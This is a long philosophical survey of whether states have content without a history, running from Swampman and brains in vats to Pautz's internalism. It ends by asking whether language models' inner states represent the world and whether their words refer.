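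Millikan's argument shows that being exactly like one human does not make something human, but not that thinking is a historical kind, as a species is. A critic could say that causal organisation makes something thought, whatever its origin, just as chemistry makes something gold. Millikan replies that if we define thinking by its organisation alone, whatever follows about thinkers will follow by logic and mathematics, leaving nothing for an empirical science to discover. That seems too strong, since researchers learn a lot by experiment about neural networks of a given design. She also relies on a comparison with eyes to get from a lack of functions to a lack of thoughts, saying that something that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. Anyone who believes that Swampman can see will reject that claim too.

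Her argument about reference is harder to answer. Suppose Swampman does have thoughts, and one of them seems to be about Davidson's wife. His actual dealings with her can't make it about her, because he might mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out. He might have a thought about molybdenum without ever coming across any. A critic therefore has to appeal to how he would respond in other circumstances, but it is hard to say which ones count. If Davidson's wife wore a good enough disguise, Swampman wouldn't recognise her. If a friend of Davidson's has a double in Australia, Swampman would greet the double as that friend if they met. He would take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one, and with his brain in a vat he might seem to see rabbits where there were none.

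We can exclude such circumstances as abnormal for Davidson, because what is normal for him can depend on the conditions in which he acquired his concepts. Swampman never acquired any concepts, so we can't use this standard for him. Millikan admits that she is shifting the burden of proof, and she shows only that several ways of choosing the circumstances fail. Still, any theory that relies on what a system would do has to specify the relevant circumstances, as Tye's theory does in saying which conditions are optimal.

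*Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains why it is so useful to treat Swampman's states as if they had content, even if they have none. It draws on SINBAD, a theory of the cortex on which the brain builds inner models of regularities in its environment, and each model represents whatever shaped it. Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches Davidson's house, but the house did not shape it. A hiker might find a rock with the same layout as the house and use it to work out where the rooms are, but the rock wouldn't represent the house. In the same way, the match between Swampman's brain and the house explains how he finds his way around, though nothing in his brain represents the house. On this view, Swampman does have beliefs and desires, but they have no content that could be true or false. When we say that he opened a door because he expected to see his mother, we are assigning a content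 to his state for convenience.

The paper then describes Swampwoman, an accidental being who looks like Millikan but whose brain matches the world so badly that she can hardly cope. We would not be inclined to say that she has many false beliefs about Millikan's family and cats, but we would be much more inclined to say this of Millikan if her own brain became scrambled into exactly the same state. This is good evidence that we consider the past when we attribute errors, but weaker evidence about Swampman, whose brain matches the world well.

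### Fisher's two brains

In *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, Fisher (2007) offers a case in which content intuitively depends on history. He first argues against mental internalism, the view that what is in someone's head at a given time fixes her mental features at that time.

Fisher imagines a planet, Pulse World, that orbits a pulsar and receives a burst of radiation 100 times a second. The native Pulselings have brains much like ours but very different bodies, and their brains have evolved to work properly only with the bursts. Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a highway and believes that her exit is coming up. On Earth, Edna is playing the saxophone and is afraid that it will squeak. For a moment between two bursts, their brains are exactly alike, yet they clearly have different beliefs.

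To show that this is conceivable, Fisher considers a neuron that becomes highly active only when it receives strong signals from two sources. If a burst adds some stimulation, a signal from either source is enough. A sufficiently complicated burst could alter each neuron in a different way, so the same brain could control a saxophonist's body without bursts and a Pulseling's body with them. Fisher doesn't claim that the laws of nature allow such bursts.

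An internalist might say that Paula isn't really thinking, because the bursts keep interfering with her brain. Fisher replies that human brains also depend on outside influences, such as a supply of oxygen-rich blood. If scientists found that the sun had always emitted pulses that human thought depends on, we would not conclude that nobody had ever thought rationally.

So far, either Paula's past or her surroundings could explain how she differs from Edna. Fisher therefore imagines that someone removes both brains between two bursts and puts them in identical vats. He appeals to a principle of "mental inertia", which says that changes outside a person's head do not significantly change her mental states until they change something inside it. So Edna should still believe that she is playing the saxophone, and Paula that she is driving. Their brains and surroundings are now alike, and only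 their pasts differ.

The two brains match for at most a hundredth of a second. An internalist could say that thinking takes longer, and that over a whole second the brains would have gone through different states. This reply is reasonable for the thoughts passing through Edna's mind, but less so for her lasting beliefs about her childhood. Fisher does not try to prove the principle of mental inertia. He says we have a strong intuitive commitment to it, so anyone who rejects it owes an explanation.

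If he is right, the past can affect content, but a system without a past might still have some content. It is hard to say what that content would be. Suppose that an accidental vat brain is exactly like Edna's and Paula's brains at that moment. Nothing in the brain or the vat favours saying that it believes it is playing the saxophone over saying that it believes it is driving. Swampman's case is easier, since he has a human body and a brain suited to controlling it on Earth. A critic of historical theories could therefore say that his body and surroundings give his thoughts their content. But if someone moved his brain to a vat, the critic would have to say that he lost that content at once, contrary to mental inertia.

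### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner tries to explain content by how a system would correct its errors. Suppose a representation N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E. N's content is the property F+ that properly functioning error correction makes N systematically likely to come to indicate better in E, if N changes at all.

Buckner illustrates this with a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as a network that learns to predict its own input. If someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, the network predicts quacking and feathers based on past experience. When these do not appear, it changes the weight it gives each feature, perhaps relying more on quacking and less on the features that decoys share with ducks. The network does not need the decoy to be labeled as one, because it only compares the input it predicted with the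 input it got. Changes that lead to more failed predictions tend not to last, so over time the representation should settle on features that reliably go together, as those of ducks do.

A learner can represent something before being able to recognise it reliably. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so her past alone doesn't explain why this was a mistake. Buckner holds that her representation meant cat because she was very likely to learn the difference. The theory relies on a tendency she already had, so it doesn't require the future to act on the present.

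Buckner doesn't discuss Swampman, but his theory seems to imply that Swampman's states have content from his first moment. In the same surroundings, Swampman would respond to a failed prediction just as Davidson would have. If a decoy fooled him, he would get better at recognising ducks, so on this theory the state it triggered would already be about ducks.

However, the definition refers to "properly functioning" error correction. If a mechanism functions properly only when it does what evolution selected it for, Swampman's mechanism can't function properly, and the theory depends on history. We could instead define proper functioning by how the mechanism actually tends to work. But then, if damage made a person steadily worse at recognising ducks, the theory might imply that the damage had changed the content of her state rather than caused errors.

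The inputs raise a similar problem. Buckner assumes that they already have simpler contents, which come from evolution or basic learning, but Swampman's inputs have no such history. His brain could still register a mismatch between predicted and actual signals, but it is less clear that this would count as detecting a misrepresentation. The theory also needs a limit on what counts as his environment, or the double in Australia will again be a problem.

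### Duplicates and copies of language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the Swampman case to language models. In "Swamp LLM", developers pre-train and post-train a model, M1. Another model, M2, starts with random parameters, as models do before training, and by extraordinary luck they exactly match M1's.

M1 and M2 would give the same answers to the same questions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that M1's states can be about the world while M2's can't, at least when M2 first comes into existence. Their first reason is that M2 has no causal history linking its states to the world. Their second is that nothing has selected those states, so they have no functions and there is no objective basis for counting some of M2's outputs as correct and others as errors.

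The lack of functions is the more important reason. Once someone types a question about Paris, M2's states will respond to text from a person causally connected to Paris. This links M2 to the world, but its states still don't have the function of tracking anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to provide such functions. Presumably the states would not all gain them at once. A few rounds of training on chemistry might give functions to the states that helped with chemistry, but it is hard to see how they could give functions to states involved only in answers about Roman emperors.

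On Buckner's theory, the different pasts of M1 and M2 would not affect their content. Identical further training would change both models in the same way, so any content that depended on those changes would belong to both or to neither.

In "Lucky Pre-Training", M2 does learn from text, but only through pre-training, and it happens to end up with the same parameters that M1 has after both pre-training and post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that M2's states can be about the world only to the extent that pre-training alone can make them so, and that extent is disputed. Any states that get their content from post-training in M1 lack that content in M2. Two identical models could therefore differ in which of their states represent anything.

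Companies run many copies of the same model, and most of these copies were never trained themselves. In that respect they resemble M2 in "Swamp LLM". But their parameters match the original's because someone copied them, so they would have been different if training had gone differently, whereas a chance duplicate like M2 would have had the same parameters whatever happened to the original.

On Millikan's definition of proper function, copies can inherit functions from earlier items that worked. A new gas gauge has the function of indicating fuel before it has measured any, unlike the gauge in a car assembled by chance in a whirlwind. If developers copy a model because the original worked, the copy's states can inherit functions in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that an image-processing system can inherit content from a text-trained language model built into it, even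 if the developers leave that model's parameters unchanged.

On a historical theory, even an imperfect copy of a model can keep the original's content. For example, developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which changes many of them slightly. On the same theory, an exact duplicate that arose by chance has no content, because it was not copied from the original.

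Copying a model copies all its states, including any that never contributed to its success. A state that did nothing useful in the original doesn't acquire a function by being copied with the rest. If the original's states had only the function of tracking patterns in text, copying them would not give the copies the function of tracking anything else.

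## Whether a brain in a vat would share our experience

On a historical theory, a language model that arose by chance would have no content, and few people will find that troubling. The same conclusion is harder to accept about a human brain's experiences. Dretske and Tye hold that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. If a brain that arose by chance in a vat represents nothing, they have to say that it experiences nothing, even if it exactly matches the brain of someone looking at a tomato.

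### From tracking to experience

Philosophers call this position tracking representationalism. As Bourget and Mendelovici set it out, it combines three claims:

1. what an experience is like consists in its representing a certain content in a certain manner;
2. the manner is a physical or functional matter, such as being available to the systems that form beliefs;
3. the content depends on what the state tracks.

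Suppose Anna sees a ripe tomato. According to tracking representationalists, the redness she is aware of is the way the tomato's surface reflects light, and the roundness is the tomato's shape. She experiences both because she is in a brain state whose function is to track them. If she later hallucinates a tomato, the state still has that function, so she still has an experience as of something red and round.

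On this theory, the accidental vat brain doesn't have Anna's experience. An experience like hers requires representing roundness and redness, and a state represents these properties only if it has the function of tracking them. None of the brain's states has such a function, because the brain has no evolutionary history. The same reasoning applies to its other apparent experiences of colours and shapes. Tye's earlier theory gives the same result if only history can determine which conditions are optimal.

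On Dretske's 1995 theory, a human brain put in a vat at birth is a different case because it inherits functions. If its visual states also supply information to its concepts, it could have an experience just like Anna's, and the brain's experience would be inaccurate.

Pautz thinks the best argument for tracking representationalism concerns space. Suppose Anna has an experience of something round. Her experience matches the world only if something round is in front of her, even when she is hallucinating. But nothing in her brain needs to be round. It would seem arbitrary for a pattern of neural firing, considered alone, to produce an experience of roundness rather than squareness. A tracking theorist can explain why it does by saying that the pattern has the function of tracking round things.

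### Whether internalism is obvious

Phenomenal internalists think inner duplicates must have the same experiences, so on their view the accidental brain must have Anna's experiences. Terence Horgan and John Tienson call a claim of this kind self-evident. Ned Block says that a brain in a vat with exactly his present brain activity would have his present experiences, and David Chalmers has claimed strong intuitive support for internalism.

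Block also imagines Inverted Earth, a planet where every colour is the opposite of what it is here. Someone takes you there while you sleep and fits your optic nerves with devices that reverse the colours again, so you wake up and notice no difference. After some years, the brain state that used to track red things tracks green ones. If its content has changed too, tomatoes should now look green to you, but intuitively they look as they always did.

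Dretske can avoid this result, because evolution on Earth fixed the state's function and leaving Earth doesn't change it. But a theory that relies on evolution implies that chance duplicates such as Swampman have no experience, so Bourget and Mendelovici see a dilemma here. Pautz objects that Block's argument assumes without defense that experience depends only on the brain.

Tracking theorists have mostly conceded that internalism is intuitive and tried to limit how much this counts against their theories. Dretske argues that the best materialist theories of consciousness are inconsistent with internalism, so we may have to give up the intuition. Pautz thinks an internalist could reply that some materialist theory might yet be consistent with internalism, or that the intuition is strong enough to outweigh the theories.

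Dretske and Tye also appeal to cases like the gas gauge assembled by chance. They argue that if people are wrong to assume that a duplicate of a gauge must be a gauge, they may be wrong about experience too. Pautz finds this weak, because a moment's thought dispels the assumption about gauges but not the one about experience. William Lycan, who defends a theory similar to Dretske and Tye's, complains that the appeal to intuition begs the question. Pautz replies, following John Hawthorne, that it is legitimate to test a theory against what seemed true before anyone proposed it.

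Pautz thinks all three philosophers conceded too much, because internalism has no such intuitive support. Euclid held that people see by rays that leave the eye and touch things. On that view, two perceivers could be exactly alike inside while one sees a round thing and the other a square one, because their rays touch different things. Many later philosophers have been naive realists, who hold that seeing a tomato is a direct relation to the tomato's own colour and shape. Others have held that people are aware of "sense data", mental objects distinct from the perceiver. All these theories allow inner duplicates to differ in experience, and though the theories may be false, that implication alone doesn't make them absurd.

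He suspects that internalism seems obvious today because people have known since childhood that experience depends on the brain. Even if every change in experience comes with a change in the brain, it doesn't follow that only the brain matters. Every change in someone's thoughts about water also comes with a change in the brain, yet externalists hold that those thoughts depend on what is in the rivers. When Anna looks from a yellow thing to a blue one, both her brain state and the colour it tracks change, so the correlation between experience and brain state supports neither side.

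This is a good reply to the claim that internalism is self-evident. It is less effective against someone who only finds it possible that the accidental brain has Anna's experience, and that possibility would be enough to refute tracking representationalism. Pautz grants that this seems possible, but he points out that most critics who rely on this intuition are materialists, and that it seems just as possible for a robot to have Anna's experience without her kind of brain state. A materialist who identifies experiences with brain states has to reject the second intuition, and so can't simply trust the first.

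The intuition Pautz takes most seriously is that what we experience now does not depend on the past. Suppose the whole universe, including Anna and the tomato, came into existence ten seconds ago exactly as it is now. On Dretske's theory, nobody in that universe has ever had an experience of red. A naive realist can avoid this consequence, since Anna is still looking at a red tomato. Pautz suggests that Dretske could explain the intuition away, though the explanation shows only that the intuition could be mistaken, not that it is. People can tell what they are experiencing without investigating their past, and may wrongly infer that the past makes no difference. A three-year-old can likewise recognise a heart without knowing that hearts have an evolutionary history.

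### The cost of internalism

Pautz is himself an internalist, but he argues that internalism has a price that its defenders have overlooked. His argument has five steps:

1. If phenomenal internalism is true, the accidental brain has Anna's tomato experience.
2. Nobody can have that experience without having an experience as of something round.
3. So the brain stands in a relation to roundness, the relation of representing it in experience.
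4. The brain has no physical or functional relation to roundness that could be this relation.
5. So if internalism is true, representing something in experience is a non-physical and presumably primitive relation, which nobody can define in other terms.

The fourth step relies on the brain's isolation. The brain tracks nothing and controls nothing, and there is no single correct way to connect it to a body.

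An internalist might try to define the relation of representing a property in experience by a list, on which a subject represents a property if the subject is in neural state N1 and the property is roundness, or in N2 and the property is squareness, and so on. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, gives two reasons why this fails. First, a list compiled from actual creatures leaves out possible creatures with other neural states and other experiences. Second, many lists would agree about human beings but disagree about some possible alien. Nothing would make one of them the right list, so there might be no fact about whether the alien experiences shapes or something completely different.

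Pautz suggests that internalists accept the conclusion and say that the brain state "grounds" the representation of roundness, meaning that the brain represents roundness because it is in that state, even though no physical definition of representing is available. This view can still count as physicalist, but it needs many basic principles linking particular neural patterns with particular properties. He admits that it looks complicated and hopes that neuroscientists will find a system in it.

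Papineau is also an internalist about experience, and he calls Pautz's relation "a kind of magic" that explains nothing. He rejects the argument's second step. In his view, an experience has features that normally go with round things, but it could have occurred without having anything to do with roundness. He notes that people tend to attribute spatial properties to experiences too readily. If an orange is to the left of a box, one part of the experience may seem to be to the left of another. But if the box is farther away than the orange, few people would say that part of their experience is farther away from them.

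Pautz can agree about the orange and the box, because he claims only that experiences represent spatial properties, not that the experiences themselves have those properties. He asks what else could explain why the vat brain's experience doesn't match its surroundings.

### Colours, smells and brain activity

Pautz accepts internalism despite its drawbacks because he thinks the empirical evidence supports it. Suppose Anna sees something blue, then something purple, then something green. Her experience of blue is more like her experience of purple than like her experience of green. If the character of her experiences depended only on the surface properties they track, those properties should show the same pattern of similarity. But Pautz reports that the type of reflectance people see as blue is, if anything, more like the type they see as green than like the type they see as purple.

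The brain provides a better match. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger found that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. Arranged by similarity, these patterns form a circle like the colour wheel, with blue closer to purple than to green.

Pautz finds the same contrast in other senses. Similarities among smells correspond poorly to similarities among the chemicals that cause them, but well to similarities among patterns of activity in the olfactory system. Researchers have reported comparable results for taste. In hearing, the ratios between perceived loudnesses do not match the ratios between the sounds' physical properties.

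This is much stronger evidence than the fact that experience changes when the brain does. The blog post *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* summarises a way to turn this evidence into a direct argument. It describes two subjects whose experiences differ although they have the same causal or informational relation to what they represent. A theory on which experience depends on content, and content depends on that relation, wrongly implies that their experiences are the same.

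A tracking theorist could say that similarity between experiences depends on how readily a person sorts or confuses things, rather than on the tracked properties. Pautz replies that comparisons between different creatures would then make no sense. We could not say, for example, that a person's experience of a tomato is more like a monkey's than a dog's. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues more generally that findings about the brain count against naive realism only when combined with philosophical premises that naive realists already reject. Something similar may be true of Pautz's argument, since it depends on the assumption that similar experiences must have similar grounds.

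The data come from subjects with bodies and an evolutionary past, so they do not show that the accidental brain has experiences. Perhaps a neural pattern produces an experience only in a brain with the right history, and the pattern then determines which other experiences that experience resembles. This would contradict Dretske and Tye, who hold that the tracked property fully determines the experience, but it would still leave the accidental brain without experience. The evidence is also mainly about colours, smells and sounds. Pautz extends the conclusion to shapes because he thinks a uniform theory of experience is simplest, which is a reasonable argument but much less direct than experimental evidence.

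### What a state tracks and what it presents

Kriegel thinks the dispute partly reflects an ambiguity in the word "represent". In his "objective" sense, a mental state represents whatever it tracks, and in his "subjective" sense, it represents whatever it presents to the subject. In his example, a machine in state S1 stimulates a brain in a vat, giving it an experience that tracks S1 but presents an apple.

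Tracking and presentation differ in other cases too. A tree's rings track its age but present nothing to the tree. If snow looked black to someone with an inverted colour spectrum, her experience would track the same surface property as ours but present a different colour. Kriegel also imagines a disembodied soul alone in empty space that happens to have a stream of experiences exactly like yours. Its experiences present everything that yours do but track nothing.

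Kriegel concludes that tracking theories may be right about objective representation and still leave subjective representation unexplained. A tracking theorist could deny that subjective representation exists, but it is hard to describe what the envatted brain's life is like without mentioning it. Or she could try to explain it as a more complicated kind of tracking. For example, Kriegel's brain and its envatted duplicate both track the signals that arrive at the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station for vision. But the theorist would still have to explain why tracking these signals, which are not apples, presents an apple.

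A more promising idea is that the experience tracks S1, while a higher-order state represents the experience as tracking an apple. Kriegel doubts that a brain in a vat could acquire such a higher-order state, since it has never had a state that tracks apples. He does not consider inherited functions, which might help with at least an apple's colour and shape.

The distinction troubles tracking representationalists less than it may seem to. They can say that Anna's experience presents a round thing because it has the function of tracking round things, and that the same is true of a human brain envatted at birth. But they say that nothing is presented to a brain or a soul without a history, and Kriegel disagrees. He argues that, given everything we know about how brains work, an exact copy of his brain with the same stimulation would have the same experiences. Pautz quotes a similar passage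 from Kriegel's earlier work as an example of the mistaken inference from correlation, since the correlations we know of might hold only in brains that track things.

### Whether the brain is mistaken

Mendelovici and Papineau agree that the vat brain has experiences like ours, and that these experiences are not in themselves relations to anything outside the mind. They disagree about what would make the experiences true. Papineau holds that this depends on the conditions in the world that the experiences correlate with, so the experiences of a brain connected to a reliable computer are usually true.

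In *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, Mendelovici (2021) compares experience to a film that plays in the head. The film shows what she calls "intentional contents", which are what the subject experiences or thinks. A brain in a vat that worries it is in one would take no comfort from learning that its experiences correspond reliably to states of a computer, because it wants to know whether the world is as it appears to be. Mendelovici thinks such a brain might reliably misrepresent its situation, which would be impossible if truth were only correlation.

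She argues that correlation is not necessary for truth either. A chance duplicate of a person has no past, so on Papineau's historical theory its experiences have no truth conditions. But the duplicate could still wonder whether the world matches its experiences, and its lack of a past doesn't seem to prevent a match.

Papineau replies that she has described only the vehicles of representation. An experience may have a rich structure, with parts that hang together like objects, but that does not mean it represents the world. In a passage that Byrne (2023) quotes, he applies this to a "cosmic" brain in a vat that would share all his conscious experiences. He thinks its states would represent nothing, like the words "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" traced by the wind on a Martian mountain, so the brain would not be deceived.

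Mendelovici acknowledges that nothing in the film can specify how the world has to correspond to it, because any instructions would be "just more movie". She suggests that subjects might be able to refer directly to their own experiences and the similarities among them, and then use these to specify what the world would have to be like. Until someone works this out, her example shows that the brain cares about something other than correlation, but not that its experiences have truth conditions of their own.

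### What this means for conscious machines

Content is not enough for consciousness, even on the theories that connect the two most closely. For Dretske and Tye, a state that tracks something is an experience only if it is also available to beliefs or other conceptual states and has nonconceptual content. Someone who shows that a state in a language model represents Paris must therefore still show that the model has something like beliefs and desires, and that the state feeds into them as a perception would. If the state is more like a thought about Paris, it fails the requirement of nonconceptual content. Dretske's version of that requirement is especially hard to apply to a model, because he reserves experience for representations whose functions are inherited rather than learned, and a newly trained model learned everything it can do.

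Bourget and Mendelovici say that a theory of this type could in principle predict whether electronic circuits feel anything. One would look for states with the right kind of access and then find out what those states track. Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that the predictions would be correct.

People often assume that whether AI could be conscious depends on whether consciousness is closely linked to biology. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) observes that tracking theories are compatible with either answer to the question about biology. Tracking is a physical relation of covariation that can be defined without mentioning living things, so the idea doesn't exclude machines. Even a definition in terms of the conditions in which a state was selected could include machines, since non-biological systems can evolve. But a tracking theorist may add that experience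 also requires neurons or some other biological state. Two people could therefore agree about tracking representationalism and about what a machine's states track, and still disagree about whether the machine is conscious.

For an internalist, tracking does not determine whether a system has experiences. If Papineau is right that a brain could be conscious while its states represented nothing, showing that a machine's states have no content would not show that it has no experiences.

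## Where the comparison of language models with brains in vats fails

Whether or not a language model could be conscious, its states might still represent things in the world. The cases of envatted brains seem to supply a quick argument that they don't:

1. A state represents something in the world only if it has a causal link to that thing and the function of tracking it.
2. If a system is cut off from the world, its states have no such links or functions.
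3. A language model is cut off from the world.
4. So a language model's states represent nothing in the world.

The first premise fits most teleosemantic theories, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a version of it. Tye's and Fodor's theories don't mention functions, so defenders of those theories would need a different premise. The accidental vat brain makes the second premise look obvious, because that brain has no link to tomatoes and no history that could give its states a function. The third premise is appealing largely because of two thought experiments about learning from symbols alone.

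### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's dictionary, in which strings of Chinese characters lead only to more strings, dates from 1990, when many AI programs applied explicit rules to arbitrary symbols. A language model's vectors are not arbitrary, because their positions reflect how people use words. But a vector that reflects how people use the word "horse" might still have nothing to do with horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how vectors that a model transforms by arithmetic could refer to things in the world without relying on anyone's interpretation.

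Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns the patterns in two castaways' telegraph messages, which puts it in much the same position as a language model. They expected it to fail when a castaway asked something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Its messages still seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

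If we imagine being the learner in either story, we would have no idea what the symbols meant. This is a good reason to doubt that the learner understands them, but a weaker reason to deny that any state inside the learner represents coconuts, because a state can have content in a system that understands nothing.

People also mean different things when they say that a model's words lack "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

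- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same thing.
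- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information, like the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor. It tied symbols to representations that preserve the shapes objects project onto the senses, and to others that pick out the features we use to sort objects into kinds. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this doesn't explain how the sensory representations come to be about anything.

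Brains in vats support their objection. Kriegel's envatted brain could link the word "apple" to many apple-like sensory states, so it has as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone. Yet philosophers disagree about whether its states represent apples, a computer or nothing. If a language model differed from a person only in lacking sensory states, an envatted brain would be the wrong comparison, because it has them.

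### Three ways of being cut off

The argument works only if "cut off" means the same thing in the second and third premises. A system can be cut off by lacking senses and limbs, any causal route from the world, or a history of selection.

A text-only model has no eyes or hands, so the third premise is true in the first sense. But the second premise is false in that sense, because the adult whose brain was put in a vat last week has no eyes or hands either, and on every historical theory her states still represent apples and trees.

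If being cut off means having no causal route from the world, the second premise is at least plausible for a system that has never had such a route. But the third premise is then false, because a model's training text came from people who live in the world. The octopus also has a route, through the castaways.

In the third sense, which concerns history, the second premise is true, because a system with no history of selection lacks the functions that teleosemantic theories require. But a trained language model has such a history, since training kept some parameter settings and replaced others. One can object that this is the wrong sort of history because it rewarded the model only for predicting text. The objection is serious, and training after the prediction stage may or may not answer it, but it concerns what training selects for and doesn't depend on the comparison with a brain in a vat.

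So no single sense makes both premises true. The argument seems convincing because a reader can easily think of the adult's missing body in one premise and the accidental brain's missing past in the other.

### What text can supply

On the view Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, text can link a model to uranium indirectly, which is the only kind of link most people have to it. If uranium had been light and harmless, people would have written different things about it, and a model trained on that text would have had different parameters.

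Such a link can provide information, though how much depends on how strictly one defines information. Suppose that 1,000 web pages give the density of uranium and 970 of them are right. The probability that a given page is right is 0.97. Dretske's 1981 definition requires a probability of 1, so no page carries the information that uranium has the density the page states. Agreement among pages helps less than agreement among independent sources would, because websites copy from each other. On that definition, most people's beliefs about uranium wouldn't carry this information either. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only a correlation that arises from causes, which text easily provides.

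However, every effect carries some information about its causes, and hardly any effects are representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that a system must use a state because of the information it carries. They also require that the state be able to misrepresent, which means it needs a function, as the frog's detector does.

A state in a language model might correlate with uranium because it responds to passages about uranium. This causal route through text is enough to refute the claim that a model has no link to uranium. But the state would also correlate with the word "uranium", and these correlations don't settle which of the two it has the function of tracking.

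A model also differs from a person who reads about uranium. The person has lifted heavy things and seen metal, and can understand the new word partly in those terms. Still, a chain of testimony has to trace back to someone who encountered the thing, and it isn't clear why that has to be the system receiving the testimony.

### Vat brains and language models side by side

The table compares two brains in vats with two kinds of model. The "programmed vat brain" is a human brain kept in a vat from birth. A computer responds to its signals, and the computer's programmer has seen real apples.

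| | Accidental vat brain | Programmed vat brain | Text-only model | Model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of input | Whatever happens to feed it | A program modelled on real things | Text, mostly by people | Text, plus search results, the output of programs and sometimes images |
| Selection history | None | Human evolution, and learning in the vat | Training on prediction, and usually post-training | The same, sometimes with training on whether its actions succeeded |
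| Effect of output | None | Changes what the computer sends next | None on the text during pre-training; in use, it may prompt a reply | Can change files or machines and receive the results |
| Dependence on others' meanings | None | Slight, through the programmer's choices | Complete | Partial, since a program's output need not be anyone's statement |

The accidental brain, the original source of the worry about isolation, resembles a language model least. It has neither the causal link nor the history that the first premise requires, while a text-only model has a causal link and a history that may qualify.

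The programmed brain is better placed than a text-only model in two ways. On most historical theories, its visual states inherit functions that concern the world outside the vat, whereas a new model inherits nothing comparable unless it is a copy of an earlier one. The programmed brain can also learn from what happens when it acts, but a model's predictions during pre-training don't affect the text it sees next. Comparing a model to a brain in a vat can therefore make the model look less isolated than it is.

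*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) describes a case that comes closer to combining the two kinds of system. A boy, Izzy, has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Somehow he learns to use it, asks people to get him out, and passes on things he has read about mathematicians. Mandelkern and Linzen expect readers to agree that he has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things he has never encountered.

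Izzy is good evidence that receiving only text doesn't rule out reference. He is weaker evidence about language models, because he has a human brain with evolved functions, he wants to get out, and people answer him. A sceptic could say that these facts, rather than the text, are why we are confident that Izzy refers to things.

The comparison with Putnam's brains in vats would hold for a model trained on text that was produced by chance but happened to read exactly like the web. Training on this text could produce the same parameters as training on the real web. The model would have a history of selection, but the string "Paris" in its training data would have no connection with Paris, so training could not have favoured a state because it tracked the city.

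A less fanciful example is a program that generates strings of invented symbols according to fixed rules. A model might predict the strings very well, and its states might track the workings of the program, much as a vat brain's states may track S1, but there would be nothing beyond the program for them to represent. Ordinary training text differs because people wrote it in response to the world. Text written by another model is still causally connected to the world, through a longer chain, as long as that chain leads back to people's writing.

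### Words that refer and states that represent

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, but nothing inside the photocopier represents him. On tracking theories, the frog's detector represents something even though the frog has no words. So whether the words a model produces refer to things is a separate question from whether its inner states do. Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with inner states and argue that outputs get their meaning from them, whereas most of the debate about outputs has begun with words.

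Mandelkern and Linzen compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts it to a friend. Luke has read only one short article about Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's result. Everything Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel better, yet Luke has said something false about Peano. Unlike the ants' marks, his word refers to Peano, because the community he got it from used it for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker can refer to a thing without experience of it or true beliefs about it. A model's inputs are also words that people have used to refer to things, so receiving only text doesn't prevent a model's words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way reference requires.

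In a reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history can't determine its reference by itself. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since nobody on Earth has ever come across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever H2O was. Appealing to experts doesn't obviously help, since even chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

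This resembles the problem of whether the frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things, because in both cases a causal link leaves too many candidates. Ostertag's example counts against the idea that history alone creates reference. It is less damaging if a model only has to borrow a reference that people have already settled. But he adds that Saul Kripke, on whose work Mandelkern and Linzen rely, required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when calling the pet. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if borrowing doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

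In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they don't need the intention. On his account, Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that a speaker goes on using a name as others did. People rarely think about this once they have learned a name, so later uses require only that they haven't decided to use it differently. An intention can secure this continuity at the start, but so can building a system that uses words as its training text does. Koch extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "tiger", which on Kripke's view people introduce and pass on much as they do names.

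*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this account of training, arguing that a model uses people's sentences only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. This comparison is too dismissive, because a count discards almost everything about how Kant used his words, while a language model preserves a great deal. The essay's appeal to ChatGPT's description of its own workings is weak evidence. But the essay is right that reproducing how people use a name is not obviously the same as taking over its reference.

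The essay argues that a model's words refer anyway, because its designers built it to give true answers. A thermostat's display of 70.3 degrees expresses a truth in the same way, though the thermostat has no intentions. This would give a model's outputs meaning, but the kind that people give to their tools, like the meaning in Dennett's encyclopedia.

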